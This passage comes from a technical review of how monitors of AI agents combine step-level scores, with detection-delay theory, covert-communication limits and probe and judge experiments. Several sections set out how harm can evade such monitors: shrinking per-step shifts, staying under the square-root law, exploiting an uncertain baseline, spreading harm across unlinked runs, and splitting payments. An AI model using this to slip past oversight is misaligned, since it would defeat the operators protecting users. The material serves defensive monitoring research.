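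The same scaling appears without normal scores. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers yes-or-no outcomes and calculates how many trials it takes to rule out an event rate slightly above a reference rate. The number grows as one over the square of the difference. Telling a rate of 46% from one of 45% takes about 22,942 trials on average, if the test passes a system at 45% with a probability of 95% and one at 46% with a probability of at most 0.625%. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit for a monitor that doesn't know the size η of the deviation in advance. With an alarm threshold *b*, the expected detection time is at most

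12 (log *b* + log(4/η) + log(3/2)) / η².

For a threshold of 1,000 and η = 0.1, the limit is about 13,200 steps.

### What rarer false alarms cost

As with CUSUM, lowering the false-positive rate delays detection by only a few steps, provided that the harm continues and the monitor can keep collecting scores. But if runs end after 100 steps, lowering the rate a thousandfold can make the monitor miss most of the harmful runs it would otherwise have caught.

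| False-positive rate | Steps for 90% detection at a shift of 0.5 | Detection in 100 steps, shift 0.5 | Detection in 100 steps, shift 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76 | 97% | 28% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 11% |
| 0.001% | 123 | 77% | 4% |
| 0.0001% | 146 | 60% | 1% |

### When the harm shrinks as false alarms become rarer

The standard logarithmic formula for detection delay assumes a fixed shift in the score distribution. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) instead models an adversary who knows the required average run length γ and picks a harmful score distribution that moves closer to the benign one as γ grows. The monitor uses the best possible rule, a CUSUM designed for the actual harmful distribution.

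Write *q* for the benign distribution and *q*ᵧ for the harmful one. The theorem gives the smallest achievable worst-case delay for large γ, which depends on the product γ*D*(*q*‖*q*ᵧ):

- If the product grows without limit, the delay is about log(γ*D*(*q*‖*q*ᵧ)) / *D*(*q*ᵧ‖*q*).
- If it approaches a positive number *y*, the delay is about γ × *D*(*q*‖*q*ᵧ)/*D*(*q*ᵧ‖*q*) × *G*(*y*)/*y*, where *G*(*y*)/*y* lies between 0 and 1.
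- If it approaches zero, the delay is about γ × *D*(*q*‖*q*ᵧ)/*D*(*q*ᵧ‖*q*).

Here *G*(*y*) = e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1, where *h* is the positive solution of e^*h* − *h* − 1 = *y*. For small shifts in the mean of normal scores, both divergences equal μ²/2, so their ratio is 1. The boundary therefore lies at shifts of about 1/√γ. If the shift shrinks at that rate or faster, the delay grows in proportion to the average run length.

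The theorem assumes independent scores, with one distribution before the harm starts and one after. It also requires the CUSUM's overshoot to vanish on average as γ grows. Ramtin and colleagues prove that this condition holds for normal scores whose mean or variance changes and for exponentially distributed scores. The condition does not hold for a fixed shift, so the theorem's first case resembles the standard formula but does not include it.

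An earlier paper, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, treats scores that arrive continuously, where the formulas are exact:

average run length = (2/μ²)(e^*h* − *h* − 1),

delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1).

They give good approximations for the example. With an average run length of a million steps, the results are as follows.

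| Shift | Average delay in steps | Total harm before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 60,500 | 605 |
| 0.001 | 564,000 | 564 |
| 0.0001 | 937,000 | 94 |

At a shift of 0.001, which is exactly 1/√γ, the delay is 56% of the average time between false alarms. At a shift of 0.0001, the alarm comes hardly any sooner than a false alarm would have.

Total harm peaks at about 770, when the shift is between 0.001 and 0.01. The peak is proportional to √γ, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer raises it tenfold. Total harm has a maximum only because the detector eventually raises an alarm even if the scores contain almost no evidence. Someone reviewing such an alarm would see steps that score much like any others and could easily dismiss it as false. The harm would then continue after the alarm, and the total would have no limit.

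### The square-root law

Researchers in covert communication study a closely related problem from the sender's side. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012), a sender, Alice, transmits to Bob over a noisy channel while a warden, Willie, listens through noise of his own. Alice wants Willie's false-alarm and miss probabilities to add up to at least 1 − ε, where a sum of 1 means he does no better than guessing. The paper proves that she can send on the order of √*n* bits in *n* uses of the channel. If she sends more than that order, then as *n* grows either Willie detects her almost certainly or Bob can't decode reliably. The result assumes that Alice and Bob share a long enough secret and that Alice knows a lower limit on Willie's noise.

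The proof starts from the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An alarm is one such event. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies this to agents: for any monitor,

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

between the evidence it receives from healthy and failing runs. This limit holds for every way of processing that evidence. A developer can only get past it by giving the monitor evidence that separates the two kinds of run better.

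By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most √(*D*/2), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Divergences add up over independent observations, so the limit after *n* steps is √(*nD*/2), which equals μ√*n*/2 in the example. At a shift of 0.01, no rule applied to the scores of a 100-step run can have a detection rate more than 5 percentage points above its false-positive rate. The limit stays constant as *n* grows only if the shift μ shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The total shift over all steps, *n*μ, then grows in proportion to √*n*.

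If the harm over *n* steps totals 4.37√*n* shift units, the mean rule with a 0.1% false-positive rate detects it 90% of the time. That total is about 44 units in 100 steps, 437 in 10,000 and 4,370 in a million. So total hidden harm can grow without limit over a long deployment, but its average per step has to fall towards zero.

The law also holds for noise that isn't normally distributed. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) proves it for a broad class of channels with discrete symbols, and Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024) study its constant for general additive noise in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*. A version also applies to steganography, which hides messages inside files such as images. Bash and colleagues note that a sender can safely alter about √*n* of a file's *n* symbols.

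This limit depends on what the warden knows. *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier work in which hidden communication can continue at a constant rate, for instance because the warden is unsure how strong the noise is. Similarly, a developer may know the benign average only to within 0.05. A shift of 0.05 could then be normal variation however long it lasts, and over a million steps it adds up to 50,000 units instead of about 4,400. A baseline that adapts to recent scores can similarly absorb slow harm.

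Huang and colleagues also replace the usual warden, who tests all the observations at once, with one who runs a Shewhart, CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts detector. Weak activity usually stays hidden from this warden if it ends within the detection delay. In the example, harm with a shift of 0.5 would usually stay hidden if it lasted only a few dozen steps.

### Harm that can be counted

Guarantees are much stronger when harm consists of visible events, such as failed transactions or deleted files, and the developer knows how often they happen in benign work. Suppose that each step of a benign run causes an event with probability at most *p*₀, whatever happened earlier. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the number of events *K* in *n* steps exceeds *np*₀ by *t* or more:

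P(*K* − *np*₀ ≥ *t*) ≤ e^(−2*t*²/*n*).

For 10,000 steps and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the margin *t* is about 186. If the reference rate is 1%, the developer expects at most 100 events and raises an alarm at 286. Any pattern that produces more than 186 excess events triggers the alarm, whether the events come in a burst or gradually. The test doesn't need independent steps or a model of the harm.

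Hoeffding's inequality sets the alarm threshold higher than necessary when events are rare. Under the same assumption, the exact binomial distribution gives a threshold of 133 events, 33 above the expected number.

Both calculations check the count once, at the end. Singh proves a similar limit for a monitor that checks after every step. It averages the likelihood ratios for many possible event rates above *p*₀, and permanently stops the agent when the average reaches 1/α. Over at least eight steps, up to a maximum of *H*, the excess can never be larger than

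√(½*H*(log(*H*/α) + (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀))) + 1.

With 10,000 steps, a reference rate of 10% and α = 0.1%, this is about 304 events. The limit holds even against an adversary who can see the monitor's running total. A likelihood ratio for a single alternative rate does not guarantee such a limit. Like a CUSUM designed for too large a shift, it can miss a rate only slightly above *p*₀, and the excess can then grow in proportion to the number of steps.

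The reference rate has to be accurate as well. If the true benign rate is 9% and the developer uses 10%, a harmful run can include another 100 events in 10,000 steps without adding to the evidence of harm. Most importantly, the monitor has to recognise the events. In the phishing run, looking up a portal and drafting an email are ordinary actions, so a counter of harmful events would stay at zero until late in the attack.

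### More audits or more evidence

When there are no clear events to count, operators can still catch more harmful runs by hiring more reviewers and lowering the threshold. At a shift of 0.1 and the permitted false-positive rate of 0.1%, the mean rule catches only 1.8% of harmful 100-step runs. Ten times as many audits would allow a false-positive rate of 1% and raise detection to 9%. A hundred times as many would allow a rate of 10% and raise detection to 39%. To catch 90% of these runs, reviewers would have to investigate 61% of all benign runs, or about 6,100 a day.

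Combining runs is far more effective. If the same agent does the same faint harm in 20 runs, the standardised mean of their 2,000 scores shifts by 4.5, and the mean rule catches the group 92% of the time. The 10,000 daily runs form 500 groups of 20, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% per group gives one false alarm every two days. If reviewers read all 20 runs in each flagged group, they still read an average of ten harmless runs a day.

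Pooling scores works because repetition adds evidence. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* describes the same effect for covert senders, who can't reuse their codes freely because repeated transmission raises the chance of detection.

But the developer has to know which runs belong together. Detection falls to 20% if only ten of the 20 runs in a group are harmful, and to 0.2% if only one is. Averaging all 10,000 runs from a day with 20 harmful ones also detects them only 0.2% of the time.

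Searching for the harmful runs wouldn't help either. Harm raises each affected run's standardised mean by only 1. By Ingster's boundary, 20 affected runs among 10,000 would need a shift of about 1.8 for any rule to reliably detect that something was wrong. Developers therefore need records that link runs, such as the agent version, the customer account or the source of the task. Harm spread across those groups remains hard to detect.

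### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if harm is rare enough. Suppose that one run in 100,000 is harmful, which means one every ten days in the example deployment. In those ten days, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms. With a detection rate of 97%, precision is

0.97 / (0.97 + 100) ≈ 1%.

Perfect detection would barely raise precision, which depends mostly on the false-positive rate. For spread harm with a shift of 0.5, reducing that rate to 0.001% raises precision to 43% but lowers detection to 77%. At 0.0001%, precision is 86% and detection is 60%.

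Fainter harm makes both figures worse. At a shift of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about one alarm in 5,500 is real. Reviewers who handle ten alarms a day would see a real one about once every 18 months.

A precision of 1% means about 100 investigations for each harmful run found, which may still be acceptable if each harmful run would do great damage. Operators therefore can't judge the monitor by the share of alarms that turn out to be real.

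### Many streams at once

A deployment may contain hundreds of agents, each with its own stream of scores. The operator may want to know whether any agent has changed, or which ones have. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) surveys methods for both questions.

To detect that something has changed, the simplest method runs a CUSUM on each stream and adds up the totals. It has the best possible first-order delay, and works well even if the streams change at different times. But if only a few streams change, the others contribute mostly noise. A method by Yao Xie and David Siegmund reduces this noise by assuming that each stream changes with probability *p*. If the log-likelihood ratio for stream *k*, at its best-fitting shift, is ℓₖ, the method adds up

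log(1 − *p* + *p*e^ℓₖ)

over all the streams. With *p* = 0.1, a stream with strong evidence of 10 contributes 7.7, while one with weak evidence of 1 contributes only 0.16.

Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 streams, with the same total strength of change spread over 1, 25, 50 or 100 of them. This method and two others designed for sparse changes had the shortest delays when a single stream changed. As more streams changed, their advantage shrank, and a method that estimates all the shifts together and pulls the estimates towards zero became more competitive. So the choice between the maximum and the mean applies to agents in a deployment as well as to steps in a run.

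Not knowing the shifts is expensive when there are many streams. If each of *K* streams may shift by a different unknown amount, the worst-case delay, multiplied by the evidence per step, is at least about

log γ + (*K*/2) log log γ,

up to a constant. For 100 streams and an average run length of a million steps, the first term is 14 and the second is 131. The usual formula, which contains only the first term, would be badly misleading here.

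To identify which streams have changed, the operator has to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported streams that haven't changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a detector with a finite average run length, however long, can't keep this rate below one in every situation. If nothing ever changes, such a detector still raises an alarm eventually, and if the operator stops at that alarm, every reported stream is a false discovery.

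A proposed measure, *error over patience*, divides the error by the expected monitoring time. If this ratio is at most α, the false discovery rate is at most α*B* for any stopping rule with an expected duration of at most *B* steps. An operator who accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over an expected 10,000 steps would set α to 0.00001.

Their main procedure runs an e-detector on each of the *K* streams and reports the largest group of *k* streams in which every total is at least *K*/(*k*α). With 500 streams, a stream reported alone needs a total of 50 million, but ten streams reported together need only 5 million each. The lower threshold shortens detection by about 18 steps at a shift of 0.5 and 460 at a shift of 0.1. The streams may depend on one another if each e-detector remains valid when the operator uses information from all the streams to decide when to stop.

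The guarantee can delay alarms. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that a detector can raise an alarm sooner if it only reports that some stream has changed, not which one, because it can combine moderate evidence from many streams. An operator could use such a detector for the first warning and wait for more evidence before accusing a particular agent.

### Scoring only some of the steps

Scoring every step with a capable judge model may cost too much. If the monitor scores a random half of the steps, evidence accumulates half as fast, so detecting faint harm takes about twice as long.

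*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) presents a more careful way to choose which steps to skip. Its detector, DE-CuSum, works like ordinary CUSUM until the sum falls below zero. It then stops scoring and adds a small constant *c* per step until the sum is back at zero, so a very innocent-looking score leads to a longer pause. If the sum falls to −0.625 and *c* is 0.05, the monitor skips 13 steps. The developer can also cap how far the sum may fall, which limits the pause.

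The constant *c* sets the share of benign steps that the monitor scores, and the alarm threshold separately sets the false alarm rate. Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that, for any fixed share, the detection delay matches that of an ordinary CUSUM to first order as false alarms become rare. In their simulations, the detector clearly outperformed one that skips steps at random. Xie and colleagues report that a Bayesian version used less than half as many observations as the full detector, with a delay within 10% of the full detector's.

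In the example, setting *c* to 0.0125 makes the monitor score about 9% of benign steps. With one false alarm per million steps, the average delay at a shift of 0.5 is roughly 130 steps if the harm starts when the sum is at zero. An ordinary CUSUM takes 86 steps, and one that scores a random 9% of steps takes about 730. The asymptotic result is less informative when the share of steps scored is very small, because Banerjee and Veeravalli observe for the Bayesian version that false alarms must then be much rarer before the result becomes accurate.

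A similar idea works when the monitor can follow only one of many streams at a time. It follows a stream until the CUSUM raises an alarm or returns to zero, then moves to the next. According to Halme and Koivunen, if only one stream changes, this rule is asymptotically as fast as watching all of them. However, the asymptotic result leaves out a constant in the detection delay, which becomes large when there are many streams. In the example, the CUSUM of a benign stream takes about three scores to fall below zero, so one pass through 10,000 streams takes about 30,000 scores.

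These savings assume that harm persists once it starts. Harm confined to one step leaves no later evidence, so a monitor that skips that step misses the harm. A monitor that scores 9% of steps would miss such harm about nine times out of ten.

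## Experiments: comparing ways to summarise recorded step scores

Researchers can test aggregation rules on recorded runs whose outcomes they know. They score every step or token once, apply several rules to the same scores and compare the results, so that any difference comes from the rules and not from the monitor or the tasks. This design can't show how common false alarms would be in real traffic, because the researchers choose the benign runs. It also provides little evidence about how early an alarm would come, because measuring that requires a test on runs in progress.

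A fair comparison sets each rule's threshold to give the same false-positive rate. If one rule misses fewer harmful runs but raises more false alarms, a different threshold might reverse the ranking. Few published comparisons meet this condition. Many also retrain the probe for each rule, so the scores change along with the rule.

### A short attack in a very long input

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on both short and very long ones. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The researchers made long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or among whole code repositories. The benign long prompts, built similarly, averaged over 900,000 tokens.

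The mean fails on such prompts because it dilutes the attack. A request of 100 tokens makes up 10% of a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.01% of one of 900,000. An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens deserve more weight. It computes a value *v*ⱼ and an attention score *a*ⱼ for each token and takes the softmax-weighted mean

Σ e^(*a*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ / Σ e^(*a*ⱼ).

The full probe adds up several such averages, called heads. But this only postpones the dilution. Suppose the attention scores of the 100 harmful tokens are 2.2 higher than those of the other tokens. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones receive half of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they receive 0.1%, and their scores would have to be 9.1 higher than the others to receive half.

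*MultiMax*, one of the new designs in the study, replaces each weighted average with the highest value of any token, which other tokens can't dilute, and sums these maxima over the heads. A second new design, the maximum of rolling means, computes the softmax-weighted mean within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. A token's weight then depends only on the tokens in the same window, however long the prompt is.

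| Rule | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

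On short prompts the rules perform similarly, but on long ones the mean and the softmax-weighted mean miss nearly all attacks. In Kramár and colleagues' results, softmax weighting raises no false alarms on long inputs and misses 88% of the attacks, which contradicts their statement that it causes too many false alarms on such inputs.

Taking the maximum score raises too many false alarms. When the researchers trained a probe with softmax weights and switched to the maximum only for testing, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 88% to zero, but the share of long benign prompts it flagged rose from zero to 44%. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long benign prompts.

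Much of this comes from how the study set its thresholds. It gave each probe a single threshold, chosen on short prompts to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The maximum score has 900 times as many chances to cross that threshold in a 900,000-token prompt as in a 1,000-token one. If the chances were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the short prompt would become 59% on the long one. A threshold that rises with input length would remove this effect. The long-prompt results therefore show how the rules perform when a developer reuses a threshold from short inputs, not how they would compare at equal false-positive rates.

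Averaging over a few tokens before taking the maximum reduces the problem, because an isolated high score no longer triggers an alarm. The exponential moving average in the table gives half its weight to the current token. If scores were independent, it would vary as much as a plain average of three tokens. This may explain why its false alarms resemble those of a pure maximum more than those of the 10-token window.

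Softmax weighting can also work if the probe is trained on long inputs. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. A probe using the maximum of rolling means gave similar results after training on short prompts alone.

The study also ran a test closer to slow harm, using synthetic conversations in which a user starts with innocent or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns. In the benign counterparts, the user also discusses security but never becomes malicious.

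| Monitor | Missed multi-turn attacks | False alarms on benign counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63% | 8% |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 36% | 3% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 26% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 14% | 20% |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | 5% | 75% |

No monitor had both a low miss rate and a low false-positive rate. The two probes that missed fewer than 10% of the attacks flagged at least 70% of the benign conversations. Even the lowest false-positive rate here is about 30 times the example deployment's limit of 0.1%. The benign counterparts are deliberately difficult, though, and most real traffic would look less suspicious.

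### Smoothing at a fixed false-positive rate

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe gives a new score for every token of the model's answer, and the system counts an exchange as blocked if the score crosses the threshold at any point.

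During training, the researchers averaged the probe's outputs over a sliding window of 16 tokens. In use, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores, and took the maximum of that average. They also changed the training objective so that the tokens with the highest smoothed scores count most. Each label covers a whole exchange, so without this change the probe would learn to treat the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as half suspicious.

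The stated purpose of smoothing is to prevent false positives from single tokens with unusually high scores, but the experiment measured its effect on missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set every version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then counted how many harmful answers got past each version in about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. Each change alone let fewer attacks through than the probe with neither, and the probe with both did best, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%.

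This still implies that smoothing can reduce false alarms. If smoothing catches more attacks at a 0.1% refusal rate, the developer could raise the threshold until detection falls back to the unsmoothed level. The refusal rate would then be at most 0.1%, though the experiment doesn't show how much lower.

This is the only comparison among these studies at the false-positive rate of the example deployment, but it measures single exchanges rather than whole agent runs. The rate is also an average over one kind of traffic. At the same setting, the probe flagged benign scientific questions more often than a separately trained classifier did, so scientists would see more false alarms than other users.

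Smoothing over about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. In theory, when scores are independent, the best window is as long as the harmful passage. But the researchers retrained the probe for each window, and a probe can learn to spread its signal to suit the window, so the 16-token result doesn't measure the length of harmful passages.

A window of 10 or 16 tokens is also shorter than most single agent actions. These experiments therefore support smoothing within a step to reduce noise from individual tokens, but they don't show whether a developer should average scores across several steps.

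### One bad step or several odd ones

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared rules across whole steps. They studied silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task undone or gets it wrong but produces no error message. Some agents handled customer requests for a simulated airline or shop, and others solved arithmetic problems or answered numerical questions about financial reports.

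Their step score measures how unusual the agent's internal state is just before it acts. They computed the mean and standard deviation of each activation coordinate over successful runs, so the score needs no examples of failure. Each coordinate's distance from its mean is measured in standard deviations, and the score is the root mean square of these distances. They chose the maximum over steps in advance as their main rule, then compared it with the mean, the average of the three highest scores and the last score. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the datasets.

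| Task and agent | Maximum | Mean | Three highest | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and shop, Llama 8B | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.710 |
| The same, with a different simulated customer | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.725 | 0.596 |
| Airline, Llama 70B | 0.834 | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.816 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen 7B | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen 32B | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.656 |
| Financial questions, Llama 8B | 0.726 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.758 |
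| Financial questions, Mistral 24B | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.690 |

The maximum score was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. Naagarajan and Streif attribute the differences between datasets to the type of failure. A customer-service agent usually fails by giving up, which produces one very unusual step, whereas a wrong calculation makes several steps slightly unusual. This is consistent with the theory of concentrated and spread harm, but there are exceptions. The average of the three highest scores beat the maximum for the larger airline agent, and the maximum won on one set of financial questions.

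Most of the differences are small, and the average of the three highest scores did well in both groups. It beat the maximum by a statistically significant margin on three datasets. Among the customer-service sets with reasonable overall detection, it trailed the maximum by at most 0.085, while the mean trailed by up to 0.159.

Some of the maximum's advantage on these tasks may come from run length, because longer runs give it more chances to pick up a high score. On a larger set of customer-service runs, the number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.716, because failing airline agents kept working longer before giving up. After the researchers removed the part of the score that transcript length could predict, the maximum's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. They didn't repeat this correction for the other rules, so the results don't show how much of the advantage is due to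 length.

The comparison does not fix a false-positive rate, and the data could hardly support a strict one. The first dataset in the table has only 21 successful runs, so one false alarm gives a rate of 4.8%. The maximum score caught 47% of the failures in that dataset with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, and 67% with thresholds set for 20%.

A high percentile is another compromise between the maximum and the mean. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, chose the 95th percentile of the step scores because the mean can dilute a brief peak and the maximum can depend on one mistaken score. They describe the percentile as more stable across judge models but give no results for the other two rules. Their runs averaged only 4.9 steps. With five scores, a common formula for the 95th percentile gives 80% of the weight to the highest score and 20% to the second-highest,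 so their percentile is close to the maximum. The study therefore provides little evidence about percentiles in runs of 100 steps, where the same formula would leave out the four highest scores.

### The shape of the score curve

All of these rules discard most of the information about when the high scores occur. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the full curve of scores over time is more informative. They applied probes to seven models that write out their reasoning before answering, and tried to predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether the answer would be harmful.

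They first compared simple ways to pool information across tokens. A probe that used only the last token had an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for mean pooling and 92.5% for maximum pooling. The last-token score was also erratic, moving by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean and maximum pooling performed almost equally well, unlike in the Gemini experiment, probably because harmful reasoning usually stays on its subject and the probe doesn't have to find 100 tokens among 900,000. The probe pooled the tokens' internal representations before computing a final score, so the result applies only loosely to rules for summarising finished scores.

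The researchers then recorded the probe's score throughout the reasoning and computed features of the curve. These included its average, variance and trend, the differences between its early, middle and late thirds, the number of peaks, and how long it stayed high. They trained a second classifier on labelled examples to combine these features.

Across 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, this classifier helped most where the original probe was weak and added little where the probe already worked well. In the 34 combinations where the probe's AUROC was below 70%, the features added 21.7 points on average.

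Part of the gain arises because the second classifier can relearn what a high score means, which gives it an advantage over any fixed rule. For one model, a probe trained on one dataset had an AUROC of only 30.7% on another, so it tended to score harmful cases lower than benign ones. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 69.3% without using the curve. The second classifier reached 80.2% after training on the original dataset and 93.3% after training on the new one, so the curve also added information.

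The useful features also differed between tasks, with no overlap between the ten most important for each. For harmful answers, the most informative features described where the curve settled, such as its last value and the ratio of that value to the maximum. For errors in mathematics, they described how erratically the curve moved. A classifier trained on one set of mathematics problems could lose nearly 19 points on another. Using the shape of the curve therefore requires labelled failures from the same kind of work, while using the maximum or the mean does not.

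The timing of high scores can also vary between models. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained models to exploit flaws in how their answers are graded, and tracked a probe's score for this behaviour as the models reasoned. The score was high early and then declined in a Llama model, but rose toward the end in a Qwen model, so a rule that relied on the final part of the curve would suit the Qwen model better. Their monitor takes a plain mean over the tokens, which doesn't depend on timing, but they didn't compare it with other rules.

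Most of the evidence for curve features consists of AUROC values. Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran one test at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%, on the difficult cases in which the written reasoning and the answer differed in harmfulness. The pooled probe and the curve classifier each caught about 40% of these cases. The classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but its lead was not statistically significant. Whether the shape of the curve helps at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is unknown.

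### Harm that no single step reveals

Every rule so far assumes that the step scores contain evidence of the harm. This assumption can fail even if the monitor scores each step well in isolation.

Suppose that a user asks an agent to pay the head of logistics. The agent looks up who that is, finds either Jake or Olivia, and then pays one of them. The payment is correct if the names match and harmful if they don't. Let *f* be the score of the lookup and *g* the score of the payment, each computed without seeing the other step. The totals are

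- *f*(Jake) + *g*(Jake) and *f*(Olivia) + *g*(Olivia) in the two benign cases;
- *f*(Jake) + *g*(Olivia) and *f*(Olivia) + *g*(Jake) in the two harmful cases.

Both pairs add up to the same number, so harmful and benign runs have the same average total. If the four cases are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every choice of *f* and *g*. Weights don't help, because they only change *f* and *g*. Each name is as common in harmful runs as in benign ones, so log-likelihood ratios computed for each step separately are all zero. A sequential test or cumulative sum built from them would stay at its starting value.

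The solution is to show the judge the earlier steps, including the lookup, when it scores the payment. The judge can then give the mismatched payment a high score, which even the maximum rule will catch. The limit therefore applies only to step scores computed without context.

He and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that signals from single steps can't reveal when an agent has drifted into a hostile goal, such as stealing data. They base this on an experiment with 108 pairs of runs. In each pair, one agent completed its task and the other drifted into a hostile goal, using only ordinary system tools. Language models scored each step on nine measures, such as how complex the command looks or whether it follows from earlier observations. The best measure had an AUROC of 73.5%.

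The experiment labelled every step of a drifting run as positive, including the steps before the drift began. Those early steps match the benign run, so no score could separate the two. If they made up half the steps in drifting runs, even a perfect step score would reach an AUROC of only 75%. He and colleagues acknowledge that the labels make the test strict. Some of the nine measures also already used the history of the run.

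Their proposed alternative also scores individual steps. A language model rates how far each action departs from the agent's assigned role, its original goal and the evidence seen so far. The prompts for the goal and evidence ratings include the earlier steps. Combining the three ratings and taking the 95th percentile over the run gave AUROCs from 97.5% to 98.9%. These figures are for whole runs, so they aren't directly comparable with the 73.5% for single steps. But they suggest that step scores can contain strong evidence of drift if the judge is told what the agent is supposed to be doing. The study doesn't report detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate for this comparison.

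### Monitors that read the whole run

A monitor can also skip step scores and judge the complete transcript at once. This could let it connect any two steps, but its judgments can become less reliable when the transcript is long.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models as judges of a banking agent. The agent has to work out from a user's emails how much she owes her friends, and then pay them. The researchers planted four kinds of violation:

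- a payment to an address that differs from the right one by a single letter;
- a payment to the wrong person for a role that a file defines, as in the logistics example;
- several payments of $3,100 in place of a forbidden transfer of $9,500;
- a payment from a budget category that the user had ruled out.

They added irrelevant email and file searches to many of the runs, making some longer than 50,000 tokens. For each harmful run, they made a benign counterpart without the violation. The judge rated each whole run from 1 to 5, and the main measure was the average rating of harmful runs minus the average rating of benign ones.

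In contexts beyond 30,000 tokens, the standard judges gave benign runs higher ratings than harmful ones. Yang and colleagues call this paranoia and attribute it to judges becoming suspicious when they can't keep track of events. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between benign and harmful runs was close to zero in the longest runs. Some judges also refused to rate runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 80% to 100% of those with split payments, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.

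Their remedy uses two model calls. The first reads the whole transcript and extracts a short ledger of relevant facts in neutral terms, and the second rates only the ledger. In the longest runs, this raised the gap above 1.5 points for most of the violations. It helped the weakest model little, and for split payments the neutral wording sometimes made the pattern look too innocent in the second call.

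The improvement would probably be smaller in deployment. The researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, so the ledger method had specific instructions on what to look for. The standard judge had only a general instruction to find suspicious behaviour. That instruction also stated that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, which would make the judge less likely to flag a payment from the wrong budget. Its ratings separated such cases poorly at every length.

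The split payments are the only violations here that a sum can reveal, provided it adds up the right quantity. Three transfers of $3,100 may each look harmless, but a running total for each recipient would show $9,300. The monitor can catch the wrong person or the misspelled address only by comparing two specific facts.

The study compared average ratings and did not set a false-positive rate. Ratings from 1 to 5 are also too coarse for strict thresholds. The newest judges tested date from 2025, so current models may fail at a different length.

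30,000 tokens isn't a general limit, even for models of that time. In the Gemini experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash processed entire prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. It missed 6% of the hidden attacks and flagged 0.7% of the benign prompts, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 55% of the attacks. The tasks differed, though, because an explicit request for help with an attack is suspicious wherever it appears, while a wrong payment looks suspicious only if the judge compares it with a much earlier instruction.

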